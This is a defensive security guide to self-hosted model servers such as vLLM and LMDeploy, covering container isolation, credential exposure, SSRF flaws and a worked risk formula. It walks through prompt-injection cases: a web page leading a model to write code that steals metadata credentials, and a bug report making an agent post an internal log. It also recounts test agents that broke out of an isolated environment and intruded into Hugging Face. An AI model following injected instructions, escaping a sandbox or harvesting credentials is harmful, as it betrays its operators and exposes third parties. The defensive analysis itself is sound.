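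The problem has continued in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a race condition in toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 that lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Diffusers had the same type of flaw when it checked a model's configuration. The toolkit's flaw can let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges, but the attack is difficult and requires some prior access, which keeps the severity score at 8.5. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw, and Red Hat knows of no workaround that meets its standards. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists the GPU Operator as affected up to version 26.3.1.

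OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment dates from 1 July, the day the flaw became public. The public descriptions don't specify the files or actions involved, so it is unclear whether code inside a running vLLM container could exploit the flaw.

At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, an IBM researcher won $50,000 for breaking the toolkit with a single bug (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The contest results don't identify the bug. A second team ran out of time. On the same day, the IBM researcher used a race condition to gain higher privileges on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an operating system that many companies run on their servers.

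### Is root in a container root on the host?

Experienced administrators often object that root in a container isn't the same as root on the host. They are right in principle, and in a careful setup the difference is large. It depends on several conditions:

- **User namespaces are on.** With this kernel feature, the host treats the container's root as an ordinary user with few rights, even if the code gets out of the container.
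- **The container has no sensitive host folders or control sockets.** Otherwise root can do damage without escaping at all.
- **Docker's normal restrictions are still in place.** Privileged mode removes most of them.
- **The kernel, the GPU driver, Docker and the toolkit have no known holes.**

The Nvidia example command only partly meets these conditions. Docker doesn't turn on user namespaces by default, and the command mounts one host folder and opens the host's shared memory. It does keep the system-call filter and the limit on capabilities. Whether the software is up to date depends on the operator. An intruder who became root in this container would still need another flaw to control the host, so the objection is mostly right about this example. It is wrong about the Intel example, where the command grants permissions that let root in the container take control of the host.

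User namespaces should also have limited the damage from CVE-2025-23266. Hooks of that type run after the container's namespaces are set up, so the attacker's code would have had only an ordinary user's rights on the host. Rootless Docker, in which Docker itself runs as an ordinary user, should have had a similar effect. Neither reliably protects against a bug in the kernel or the GPU driver, because the kernel enforces these limits.

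The objection also doesn't apply to the prompts and keys in the server's memory, which an intruder can read without leaving the container.

### What stronger isolation costs

The main drawback of non-root images is the time spent on file permissions. With vLLM, the operator has to move the mounts from `/root` to `/home/vllm` and give group 0 write access. Clusters that assign user IDs automatically can also work if the user belongs to group 0. vLLM doesn't officially support users outside that group because they may be unable to write to folders the server needs.

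User namespaces cause similar trouble, because a folder that belongs to the right user on the host may appear to belong to another user in the container. Docker also doesn't allow user namespaces with privileged mode or the host's network, so vLLM's Intel command would need changes. According to Docker, rootless Docker fails to start without a reserved range of user IDs for its containers.

Dropping capabilities has almost no effect on speed, and a server on port 8000 can probably run without any of them. But if root can no longer bypass file permissions, it may be unable to write to a cache folder owned by the user who started the container. The operator then has to fix the folder's ownership, as they would with a non-root image, so they might as well use a non-root image.

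A read-only file system stops an intruder from replacing vLLM's code, but the operator still has to provide writable folders for temporary files, downloads and compiled code, and hostile code can use these too. The cache of compiled code is the riskiest of them, so it is safer to discard it with each container, as the example command does. A read-only file system also does not stop hostile code that stays in memory.

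A virtual machine gives stronger protection than a container because it has its own kernel. Wiz argues that containers shouldn't be the only barrier between customers and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. In their talk *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) also suggest gVisor, which handles most of a container's system calls in a separate program, so fewer reach the host's kernel. GPU work still has to reach the host's driver, though, so gVisor removes less of the risk for a model server than for an ordinary website.

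The simplest way to use a GPU in a virtual machine is to assign the whole GPU to it. Other virtual machines then can't use that GPU, which is expensive if the model is busy for only part of the day. Nvidia also sells software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines, but those machines then rely on shared code again. AhnLab's advisory on CVE-2026-24187 lists this software among the affected products.

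Even a separate virtual machine doesn't isolate customers who use the same vLLM process. The vLLM project recommends a dedicated instance for each customer who must be isolated from the others. Each instance needs its own copy of the weights in GPU memory, so for a large model this can cost far more than any of the other measures.

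## Credentials an agent can reach

An intruder who can't get out of a container can still do damage elsewhere if the container holds a working credential, which is a token, key or password that gives access to another system. Most credentials work for whoever presents them, so the container's restrictions no longer help once someone outside has a copy.

A process or an agent can reach a credential in three ways:

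- **Reading:** it opens the file, environment variable or memory that contains the secret.
- **Obtaining:** it asks a service that hands out credentials.
- **Causing its use:** it gets another program to act with the secret, which stays hidden.

Code running in vLLM can read `HF_TOKEN` from the example server's environment. On a rented cloud machine, it may also be able to get temporary credentials for the cloud provider's other services from the provider's metadata service, which programs can contact only from inside the machine. Someone who searched the machine's files for secrets before the code requested these credentials might find none.

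To illustrate the third way, suppose a company connects an agent to its bug tracker. The tool that posts comments holds the tracker's token, and the model supplies only the text. A stranger files a bug report containing an instruction to paste an internal log into a public comment. If the model follows it, the tool uses its own token to post the log. The stranger never had the token, and no vendor can issue a patch, because every program did what its developers intended. Security engineers call a program misused this way a confused deputy.

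The Ollama servers that passed strangers' requests on to paid models are a simpler case.

### Where the secrets are

vLLM uses `HF_TOKEN` to download models whose publishers restrict access. Qwen3-0.6B is public, so the example command would work without the token, and leaving it out is the best protection. If the token can also write to its owner's repositories, an intruder could use it to change models that other servers download.

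The command also exposes the token outside the container. The shell replaces `$HF_TOKEN` with the token before it starts Docker, so the token becomes part of the command's arguments. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc(5)*, every user on a machine can by default read the arguments of every process. Writing `--env HF_TOKEN`, with no value, passes the variable to the container without putting the token in the arguments.

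Mounted folders can also expose credentials. Hugging Face's login command saves the user's token in `~/.cache/huggingface` by default, and the example mounts that folder, so a user who has logged in this way gives the container a token even after removing the `--env` line. Mounting only the `hub` subfolder, which holds the downloaded models, avoids this. A mounted home directory may also expose cloud logins and image registry passwords.

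Many organisations run model servers on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines. It runs them in pods, each holding one or more containers, and gives programs identities called service accounts. By default, each pod contains a file with a token for one of these accounts. The token gives access to the Kubernetes API with whatever rights an administrator has granted the account. The default account normally has very few rights, but a team may have added some for another program that uses the same account. An inference server rarely needs the API, so the operator can usually keep the token out of the pod by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false`.

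The large cloud providers put their metadata service at 169.254.169.254, an address valid only on the local network link. The service issues credentials with the permissions of the role that the operator attached to the machine. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) argues that machines serving vision models typically have broad roles, which cover stored models, training data and often other cloud accounts. It gives no figures, but a server that keeps its weights in cloud storage does need permission to fetch them.

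### How one process reads another's environment

Linux presents information about each running process as files under `/proc`. One of these files, `environ`, contains the environment variables the process started with, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). When another program opens the file, the kernel checks whether that program may inspect the process, using rules related to those for debuggers. An ordinary program generally passes if it runs under the same user account, and root can read the file for nearly any process it can see. A helper script that shares vLLM's account can therefore read `HF_TOKEN` from vLLM's `environ` file without exploiting a flaw.

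The `environ` file doesn't reflect changes a server makes to its environment variables after it starts. A token stays in the file even if the server reads it and then deletes the variable, and variables added later don't appear.

Two settings do not prevent this kind of reading, although they seem to. One is Yama, a Linux security module that restricts which processes may attach to (trace) others. Attaching also gives access to secrets in memory that were never in the environment. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* gives the example of a compromised chat program that attaches to the user's browser or SSH session to collect more credentials. At Yama's level 1, a process can normally attach only to programs it started. However, *Documenting ptrace access mode checking*, a draft for the Linux manual, puts opening `environ` in a separate class of less dangerous "read" operations. Yama's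 levels apply to attaching, so they leave `environ` readable.

The other setting is the `/proc` option `hidepid=2`, which vLLM recommends to stop processes under the same user from reading each other's environment. But according to the Linux man-pages, the option hides processes that belong to other users, so it doesn't help here. vLLM also suggests running the processes under different users or in separate containers that can't see each other's processes, and both of these work.

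An agent on the same machine as the example server probably runs under the developer's account, while the server runs as root, so the agent can't open the server's `environ` file. It may not need to, because the token came from the developer's shell, and an agent started from that shell inherits a copy. If the developer can control Docker, an agent running under the developer's account can also use Docker to list a container's environment variables.

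### How vLLM copies variables through Ray

Ray is a framework for running Python programs across several machines, and vLLM can use it for models too large for one machine. The process that starts the job, called the driver, sets up workers on the other machines.

The 405-billion-parameter model from the first section runs on 16 GPUs in two machines. Its operator might start the driver with three secrets in its environment: a Hugging Face token, a cloud storage key and a key for an internal billing service. vLLM's current Ray component, RayExecutorV2, copies the driver's environment variables to every worker, except a few that are specific to each worker and any the operator has excluded. All 16 workers then have all three secrets, although they need at most two to load the model and none to compute answers. If the operator set vLLM's own API key through an environment variable, the workers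 receive that too.

vLLM copies so many variables because workers need its settings, options for communication between GPUs and sometimes a Hugging Face token, and a missing variable can cause an error that is hard to trace. Another function in vLLM's Ray code copies only variables that vLLM has registered, those whose names begin with certain prefixes, and those on a built-in or user-supplied list. It would not copy a storage key with an unfamiliar name unless somebody had listed it.

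vLLM warns that another process under the same user on a worker machine may be able to read the copied secrets, for example through `environ`. The details are a little more complicated. In the source code of vLLM, the driver sends the variables after the workers have started, so a worker's own `environ` file probably doesn't show them. A program that the worker starts afterwards would normally inherit them, and they would appear in that program's file. Code inside the worker, such as Python from the model's repository, can read them directly. The warning is therefore right about the danger, but an administrator who checked only the workers' `environ` files could wrongly conclude that nothing had been copied.

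#### One trust domain

vLLM treats the entire Ray cluster as a single trust domain, which means that it trusts anyone who can run code in the cluster as much as the driver itself. It makes no attempt to keep the driver's credentials from the workers. This follows Ray's own security model, in which anyone who can connect to a cluster can run code on any of its machines. Ray says that operators must enforce security and isolation outside the cluster.

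vLLM concludes that copying fewer variables would not create a meaningful security boundary. This is correct for an intruder who can submit jobs to Ray, because they could run one on the driver's machine and look for the secrets there. Copying matters more if the intruder can only read files or memory on one worker machine. It also matters if the operator put the driver and workers in separate pods precisely so that the workers would not have the driver's keys.

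#### The recommended exclusions

Operators can list variables that vLLM should not copy in a file called `ray_non_carry_over_env_vars.json`, which by default belongs in `~/.config/vllm`. vLLM's sample list has seven names, including `HF_TOKEN`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and a made-up internal service key. The list has several limits:

- vLLM compares whole names, so an entry such as `AWS_*` does not exclude every variable that begins with `AWS_`.
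- If someone adds a new secret to the driver next month, vLLM copies it until someone adds its name to the list.
- Workers without `HF_TOKEN` may be unable to download a restricted model, unless they already have the files or a token of their own.
- Anyone who can submit jobs to the cluster can still go after the driver directly.

vLLM fills in environment variables that are missing on a worker but never overwrites existing ones. An operator could therefore also start Ray on the worker machines with an `HF_TOKEN` that can read only the one model the workers need, and the driver's more powerful token would not replace it.

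vLLM also recommends keeping secrets out of the driver's environment altogether, for instance by using a secrets manager or a mounted file. This is more reliable than the exclusion list, because nobody has to remember to update it. Code that runs under vLLM's account on the driver's machine may still be able to open the mounted file, but the secret doesn't spread to the other machines.

Restricting access to Ray itself deals with the larger problem. vLLM advises operators to put the cluster on an isolated network, use Ray's TLS authentication to control which machines can join, and keep Ray's client port and dashboard away from untrusted networks.

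### A prompt injection through the code interpreter

vLLM's demonstration tools, which an operator turns on with `--tool-server demo`, include a browser and the Python interpreter whose container has no network isolation by default. Depending on the setup, code in that container may be able to reach services such as PyTorch's open coordination port, and the metadata address.

On a cloud machine, an attack could go like this:

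1. A user asks the model to summarise a web page, and the browser tool fetches it.
2. The page contains instructions for the model, presented as a necessary part of the task. Both the page and the user's request reach the model as text in one prompt, and the model has no reliable way to tell whose instructions it should follow.
3. The model complies and writes a short Python program, which the interpreter runs.
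4. The program asks the metadata service for the machine's credentials.
5. The program sends the credentials to the attacker over the internet, which the container can normally reach.

Such an attack can fail because the model ignores the instructions, the machine has no role attached, or the metadata service refuses the request. vLLM describes the attack as possible but doesn't report that anyone has carried one out. Still, the operator can't rely on the model to refuse, because model output is untrusted input to the server.

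The interpreter's container has its own environment and files, so a program running there can't read vLLM's `HF_TOKEN` unless someone has passed it in. The program may still be able to obtain the machine's credentials, as in the attack above. The browser tool lets the model cause a secret to be used without ever seeing it. The tool searches the web through a paid service called Exa, with a key that the operator supplies as `EXA_API_KEY`. A hostile page could make the model run hundreds of searches at the operator's expense, or put confidential text from the conversation into a search query.

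If vLLM itself runs in a container, the operator may be tempted to mount Docker's control socket there, because the interpreter needs Docker to start containers. An intruder in vLLM's container could then use the socket to take over the host.

vLLM calls the interpreter a reference implementation and suggests that production deployments consider building a stricter sandbox. Operators who want only the browser can also restrict the tools. When clients request the built-in tools through the API's `mcp` tool type, vLLM allows only those named in `VLLM_GPT_OSS_SYSTEM_TOOL_MCP_LABELS`, so leaving out `code_interpreter` turns the interpreter off for these requests. If the variable is empty, none of the built-in tools are available this way.

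### Server-side request forgery in LMDeploy

An attacker may not need an agent or a code interpreter to reach the metadata service. If the inference server fetches images from URLs that clients supply, a client can give it an internal address. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server contact an address that the attacker can't reach directly.

LMDeploy, an inference engine developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory, had this flaw in its support for vision models. According to the project's security advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026) reproduces, the function that loads images fetched any web address without checking whether it was private or internal. The flaw was easier to exploit because, by default, the server listened on all network interfaces and required no API key. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a severity score of 7.5 and affects every version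 before 0.12.3.

Igor Stepansky of Orca Security discovered the flaw. He demonstrated it by calling the image function with the address of a small test server on the same machine and showing that the request arrived. This proves that LMDeploy would contact internal addresses. The advisory also says that an attacker receives cloud credentials, but the demonstration didn't include that step. The metadata service replies with text, while the function expects an image, so the attacker would also need some way to get the text back, which the advisory doesn't show.

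According to Sysdig, an attacker who could not see the reply could still tell from LMDeploy's errors whether an internal port was open.

#### The attempt that Sysdig recorded

Sysdig set up a honeypot with a vulnerable version of LMDeploy shortly after GitHub published the advisory in its main database on 21 April 2026. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes. The attacker first requested the machine's cloud credentials, and later looked for databases and other services on the same machine, tested whether the server could contact the internet, and tried to disconnect part of a distributed LMDeploy deployment.

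The 12-hour figure depends on when the count starts. LMDeploy's developers published the advisory in their own repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig does not count from that date because such advisories are hard to find without watching each project. Any attacker or operator who was watching the project had more than 12 hours.

Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time of the attack. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33626*, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA dated 21 April listed exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept existed. Both statements can be true because the advisory itself contained a sample request.

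At least one person tried the attack on the honeypot, even though LMDeploy is a fairly obscure engine. This doesn't show that anyone has stolen credentials from a real LMDeploy server, and Sysdig names no victim. Sysdig has a commercial interest because it sells software that detects such attacks, but it published the attacker's requests with their exact times.

#### An incomplete fix

NVD's *CVE-2026-33626 Detail* lists 0.12.3 as the version that fixes the flaw. An operator who updated to it was still exposed to a related attack. LMDeploy now checked the address in a client's request, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), published in July, it didn't repeat the check when the server at that address redirected it to another one. An attacker could submit the address of their own public server, which would pass the check, and have that server redirect LMDeploy to the metadata service.

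The second flaw affects LMDeploy versions up to and including 0.14.0. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* lists the fix as a commit rather than a numbered release, so operators have to check that the version they install includes it. The flaw's severity score of 7.7 reflects a high loss of confidentiality in other systems and no damage to LMDeploy itself.

The check suggested in the original advisory had another gap. It looked up the IP address behind a host name, but the download would then look up the name again, so someone who controlled the name could give a public address the first time and an internal one the second. Diffusers had the same kind of gap between check and use.

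vLLM can also fetch media from addresses that clients supply. Instead of trying to recognise every dangerous address, an operator can use `--allowed-media-domains` to list the sites from which vLLM may load media. The list also applies to files that clients name in batch transcription and translation jobs. vLLM recommends turning off redirects as well, with `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`, so that a permitted site can't send the server elsewhere. The operator has to set both options. A team that serves only its own pictures loses little by using them, but a public service whose users link to pictures from all over the web would find a short list impractical.

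### Which kind of reach each remedy removes

No single measure removes all three kinds of reach.

| Remedy | Reading | Obtaining | Causing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | still possible, but the token soon expires | still possible, and an intruder can ask again | no effect |
| Narrow scopes | still possible, but the token opens less | the same | allows fewer actions |
| Proxy that holds the secret | removed for that secret | no effect | still possible within the proxy's rules |
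| Limits on outgoing traffic | still possible, but sending the secret away is harder | removed if the metadata address is blocked | removed only for blocked destinations |

**Short-lived tokens** help most against leaks that are discovered late. If a token expired after an hour, a thief who finds it in an old log can't use it. But an intruder who is still inside the server can read its replacement, and credentials from a metadata service are already temporary. In the bug-tracker example, the tool would use whatever token was valid when the model called it to post.

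**Narrow scopes** reduce the harm from all three kinds of reach but remove none of them. A Hugging Face token that can read only one model would be of little use to an intruder who already had the model's files. If the bug tracker's token had allowed posts only to private projects, the agent couldn't have published the log. The drawback is that someone has to find out which permissions a program needs and change them when the program changes. Teams in a hurry often grant too much, and a model server's cloud role is easy to forget once the server works.

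#### A proxy that holds the secret

With a credential proxy, the agent sends its request without a secret. The proxy checks the request against its rules, adds the token and forwards the request to the service. The token never enters the agent's environment or the model's prompt, so a prompt injection or a hostile program in the agent's container can't copy it, as long as the proxy runs somewhere they can't inspect and the service doesn't repeat the token in its reply.

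The proxy improves security substantially because an intruder loses access as soon as they lose control of the agent, whereas a stolen token would keep working from their own computer. The proxy can also log every use of the token.

But an agent can still misuse a credential it doesn't know. The proxy in the bug-tracker example would add the token to a request that posts the harmful comment, as it would for a useful one, unless it had a rule against public comments. Rules about destinations or types of action are easy to write, but rules about content are much harder because the proxy would have to recognise that a block of text is an internal log.

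The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it holds many secrets in one place, like the LiteLLM gateways that used the sample administrator key.

#### Limits on outgoing traffic

Sysdig recommends letting inference servers contact only the storage that holds their models and the systems that collect their logs. This restriction would stop an intruder from sending secrets to an arbitrary server. An operator who downloads models in advance can block Hugging Face as well.

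Limits on a server's outgoing connections do not fully prevent the theft of secrets. If the server is allowed to upload files to a large storage service, an intruder may be able to upload them to their own account there. A client who attacks the server through its API may not need an outgoing connection, because the server's response to the client's request can contain the secret.

On AWS, security groups, the usual way to restrict a machine's connections, don't filter traffic to the metadata service, so the operator has to change the service's own settings or use a firewall on the machine. One of the two settings Sysdig recommends requires version 2 of the service, in which a program first has to send a special type of request to get a session token. LMDeploy's image function could send only ordinary download requests, so it couldn't have obtained a token.

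Requiring version 2 of the instance metadata service wouldn't stop code in vLLM's interpreter, which can send any type of request. Sysdig's other setting is more useful here because it limits the session token to one network hop, too few to reach a container on Docker's default network. The token can still reach a container that uses the host's network, so this protection depends on a flag in the command that started the container.

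The interpreter would be safer with no network connection. It could still do calculations and return the results, but it couldn't install packages or fetch data. Users who want it to do those things could instead give it access to a small set of approved downloads.

Sysdig also suggests an alert whenever an inference process contacts an internal address, which it says should never happen in normal operation. That may be true of a single server that loads everything from local disk. But a vLLM deployment across several machines constantly exchanges data over internal addresses, so its operator would do better to alert on contact with the metadata address and with ports the deployment doesn't use.

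#### Taking away the tool

The only complete way to stop an agent from using a secret through a tool is to remove the tool. An agent that sorts bug reports, for example, may not need to post public comments. If it can only write drafts, a stranger's instructions in a bug report produce a draft that nobody publishes. If the agent does need to act, a person can approve each action first. This works for a few important actions a day, such as payments, but someone who has to approve a hundred harmless comments will probably stop reading them.

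## How entry, privilege and credentials combine

In an afternoon, a team could pin the example server's model, move the server to an ordinary user account or remove its tokens. A rough calculation can help the team decide which to do first and estimate how much risk remains until the other two are done. The numbers in this calculation are estimates rather than measurements.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that risk depends on a model, its application and the authority people give it, so two deployments of the same model can carry very different risks. The survey lists five factors for a risk score, including exposure and impact, but does not specify how to combine them. A short formula is enough for the three properties considered here.

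### A formula with invented numbers

Hostile code can enter the process through requests, such as a crafted video, or through artifacts, such as a changed Python file in the model's repository. Suppose the yearly chance is 0.02 for requests and 0.03 for artifacts, and that the two are independent. The chance of a year with neither is 0.98 × 0.97, so the yearly chance of entry, E, is about one in twenty:

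```
E = 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494
```

Once inside, the code can take every credential the process can read. Suppose these are worth P = 100, in any unit, and the host holds other credentials worth H = 400 that the code can take only if it escapes the process. If the chance of escape is u = 0.5, the average loss per entry is P + uH = 300.

An agent's tools are a separate source of loss. Let s = 0.04 be the yearly chance that somebody gets the agent to misuse a tool, for instance by prompt injection, and T = 50 the cost when it happens. Then:

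```
Expected loss = E × (P + u × H) + s × T
              = 0.0494 × (100 + 0.5 × 400) + 0.04 × 50
              = 14.8 + 2.0
              = 16.8
```

All of these inputs are invented. They are useful for seeing how the properties interact, not for estimating anybody's actual loss.

### One measure at a time, then together

Suppose pinning and a well-kept mirror reduce the artifact chance to 0.005, lower privilege cuts u to 0.05, and removing credentials leaves P at 10 and T at 5.

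| Measures in place | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| none | 16.8 |
| pinning and mirroring | 9.5 |
| lower privilege | 7.9 |
| fewer credentials | 10.6 |
| pinning and lower privilege | 5.0 |
| pinning and fewer credentials | 5.4 |
| lower privilege and fewer credentials | 1.7 |
| all three | 0.95 |

On its own, pinning divides the loss by 1.8, lower privilege by 2.1 and fewer credentials by 1.6. All three together divide it by almost 18. If their separate effects multiplied, they would divide it by only 6 and leave 2.8.

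Combining lower privilege with fewer credentials helps more than either measure alone, because the formula adds the credentials in the process to those on the host. Lower privilege protects the host's credentials but leaves the 100 in the process exposed, while removing the process's credentials leaves an expected 200 exposed on the host. Using both measures cuts the average number of credentials exposed per entry from 300 to 30.

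Measures don't always reinforce each other like this. Pinning and lower privilege together leave 5.0, slightly more than the 4.5 that multiplying would give, because neither affects the tools. The tools contribute 2.0, which is a small share at first but 40 per cent of the 5.0 that remains.

The order of the measures also affects how much work each one saves. Pinning saves a little over 7 hours if it is the only measure, but only 0.7 if the other two are already in place. A team that has done those can reasonably leave pinning until next week.

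Only the credential measure reduces the loss through tools. In the bug-tracker example, no hostile code had to run on the server, so the commit it loaded and the account it uses don't matter. A narrower token lowers T, and removing the tool lowers s.

Even a perfect version of a single measure would leave a large expected loss. The loss would be 8.0 if artifacts could never carry hostile code, 6.9 if code could never leave the process, and 9.9 if neither the process nor the tools held any credentials.

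### What the formula gets wrong

Nobody knows the chances, and estimates can vary widely. For one ransomware scenario, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected estimates from experts simulated by language models. The estimates for the privilege-escalation step are 0.18, 0.76 and 0.95, and those for the success of the whole attack range from 0.004 to 0.15. The unprotected server's expected loss would be 10.5 with u at 0.18 and 25.7 with u at 0.95. The estimates are simulated opinions about a different kind of attack, so an operator can't use them to determine u, but they are a good reason to distrust the decimals in 16.8.

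The assumption that requests and artifacts are independent is harmless. E would be 0.03 if the two always struck in the same years and 0.05 if they never did, so the expected loss would be between 11 and 17.

A positive correlation between E and u raises the expected loss more. An attacker who is good at getting in is probably also good at getting out. If attackers are weak in half of all years (E = 0.0088, u = 0.1) and strong in the other half (E = 0.09, u = 0.9), both averages are the same as before, but the expected loss rises to 23.3.

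*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the banking term "wrong-way risk" for this, meaning that the exposure grows in the same circumstances that make a failure more likely. A capable attacker, for instance, suppresses logs and tries to act faster than the people repairing the damage. The paper also counts permissions that nobody normally uses, because an attacker will use them. P should therefore reflect everything a token can do. If a server uses its token only to read one model, but the token can also overwrite the company's other models, P should include the value of those other models.

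The same paper treats an agent's chance of a harmful action as a small hazard at every step. A hazard of 1 in 10,000 per task, over 400 tasks a year, gives roughly the 0.04 used for s. An agent that does twice as many tasks then has nearly twice the chance of misuse. (The paper says more than twice, which can't be right if the hazard stays constant.)

Privilege and credentials are also less separate in practice than in the formula. Root in a container can read the environment of every process there, so P depends on the account. A credential can also raise privilege, since a token that controls Kubernetes or Docker may give access to the host without any software flaw. If removing credentials also halved u, removing them alone would leave 5.6, which is better than lowering privilege.

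The figure for pinning is probably the most optimistic, because it depends on five sixths of the danger from artifacts coming from changes after review. If half of the danger comes from files that were already bad when the team approved them, pinning leaves an expected loss of 12.4, not 9.5. Worse, an operator might pin the container image and forget to update it. If the missed fixes doubled the chance of entry through requests to 0.04, the expected loss would be 15.4, and most of the benefit of pinning would be gone.

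An average loss doesn't show how likely a disaster is. With the original numbers, nothing happens in 91 per cent of years, but the operator loses 500 in one year out of 40. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which combines the frequency of incidents with a distribution of losses, notes that its distribution understates the most extreme cases. A company that couldn't survive losing everything on the host should look at the chance of that event. Lower privilege cuts it from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent and pinning halves it. Removing credentials from the process doesn't change it, unless an attacker would have used them to get from the process to the rest of the host.

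### Which conclusions survive other numbers

The next table applies the same measures to four other invented deployments. Each differs from the original only as described. As before, pinning removes five sixths of the artifact chance, and the credential measure removes nine tenths of P and T.

| Deployment | No measures | Pinning | Lower privilege | Fewer credentials | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
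| Original example | 16.8 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 0.95 |
| Dedicated machine, powerful tokens in the process (P = 400, H = 50) | 23.0 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Server open to the internet (request chance 0.2) | 69.2 | 63.2 | 28.9 | 47.2 | 6.3 |
| Agent with powerful tools (T = 500) | 34.8 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| Laptop that loads many strangers' models (request chance 0.002, artifact chance 0.06) | 20.6 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 0.56 |

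No single ranking of the measures holds for every row. Each comes first in at least one, so advice that always starts with pinning, or always with containers, will be wrong for some deployments. Pinning does very little for a server that is open to the internet, and lower privilege does very little on a machine where the process already holds everything valuable.

Combining the measures is still better, since all three together leave less than half as much as the best single measure in every row. The tools also keep their special position, because it follows from the formula's structure and not from any number in it.

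The loss depends only on the product of u and H, whatever their values. Moving nine tenths of the host's valuable credentials to another machine therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as making escape from the process ten times less likely. Moving the credentials is much easier for people who don't know how to harden a container.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the best-documented recent case, the steps were less orderly than in the formula, where an attacker first gets in, then perhaps gains privilege, and then takes credentials.

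Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset made a worker in the company's data-processing pipeline run hostile code. The intruder then gained control of the machine running the worker, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, and they had broken out of an isolated environment to look for the test's solutions.

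The entry point was a data pipeline and, as theCUBE Research's *When Your Own Model Won't Defend You* also stresses, not an inference server. The intrusion is therefore not evidence of how often attackers break into engines such as vLLM. It resembles the artifact route, in which opening a stranger's file causes a program to run code. Pinning the dataset's version would not have helped, because the attackers wrote the dataset and no earlier, harmless version existed.

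The agents obtained credentials before they ran any code. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet, and some of these allowed them to upload files. A flaw in the pipeline then revealed a worker's environment variables, including production secrets. After that, they used another flaw to run commands. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which also separates the leak of secrets from the running of code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates both events to 11 July.

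The agents used the worker's credentials to gain root on at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a cluster, where they found more credentials. Credentials helped them get in and gain privilege, and they also took credentials. Because E and u both depended on credentials, the case for removing them is stronger than it appears from the 10.6 in the first table.

The intrusion also shows that u isn't fixed. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 attacker actions. If each new way out of a process had only a 5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who could try 14 independent ones would succeed 51 per cent of the time, about the same as the operator's initial u of 0.5. Software that tries one route after another makes such persistence easy.

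Repeated attempts don't help an agent whose credential lacks the necessary permission. In one run, an agent obtained a worker machine's temporary credentials, but Kubernetes refused its requests for secrets and for information about the wider cluster. Other agents got much further with a different credential from the same kind of worker, which the first credential's narrow permissions did not restrict.

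The agents did less damage than their access allowed. According to the timeline Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. A thief looking for money might have used the same credentials very differently, so the actual loss is a poor guide to how useful P and H could be to an attacker.

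Teams that think they have nothing worth stealing may still be targets. *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that the agents targeted Hugging Face as a shortcut to something else they wanted. If that becomes common, an organisation's own value will be a worse guide to E than it used to be, though one case can't show that it will.

Most of this evidence comes from the two companies involved, OpenAI and Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended scepticism about the early accounts, partly because a story about a dangerously capable model is also good marketing. The two companies' accounts have since matched on some details. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The research groups METR and Redwood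 Research also examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Microsoft describes an attack closer to the artifact route into a self-hosted model. A compromised software package runs inside an inference container, and 86 seconds later the cloud's metadata service receives a request for credentials. Microsoft worries that nobody will notice, because AI workloads often request such credentials for legitimate reasons. An alert on contact with the metadata address is therefore useful mainly on servers that never need to contact it.

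### An order of measures for a small team

For a team with one server and a few users, the effort these steps take matters as much as the formula. Most are small changes to the command that starts the server.

1. Limit who can connect. Publishing the port only on 127.0.0.1 takes a few seconds, and a proxy with a login can admit colleagues later. In the table's open server, bringing the request chance back from 0.2 to 0.02 would save about 52, more than any of the three measures on its own.
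2. Take credentials away from the server and the agent. For the example server, that means leaving out `HF_TOKEN`, mounting only the `hub` subfolder and narrowing the agent's tokens. This is the only one of the three measures that also covers the tools.
3. Keep other valuables off the machine. A developer's laptop, with its source code and cloud logins, is a bad place for a model server that strangers can influence. A spare computer is better. If that isn't possible, the agent should at least run under its own account.
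4. Update the engine, then pin the model and the image, and put a date in the calendar for the next engine update.
5. Run the server as an ordinary user, with its own shared memory and without privileged mode.

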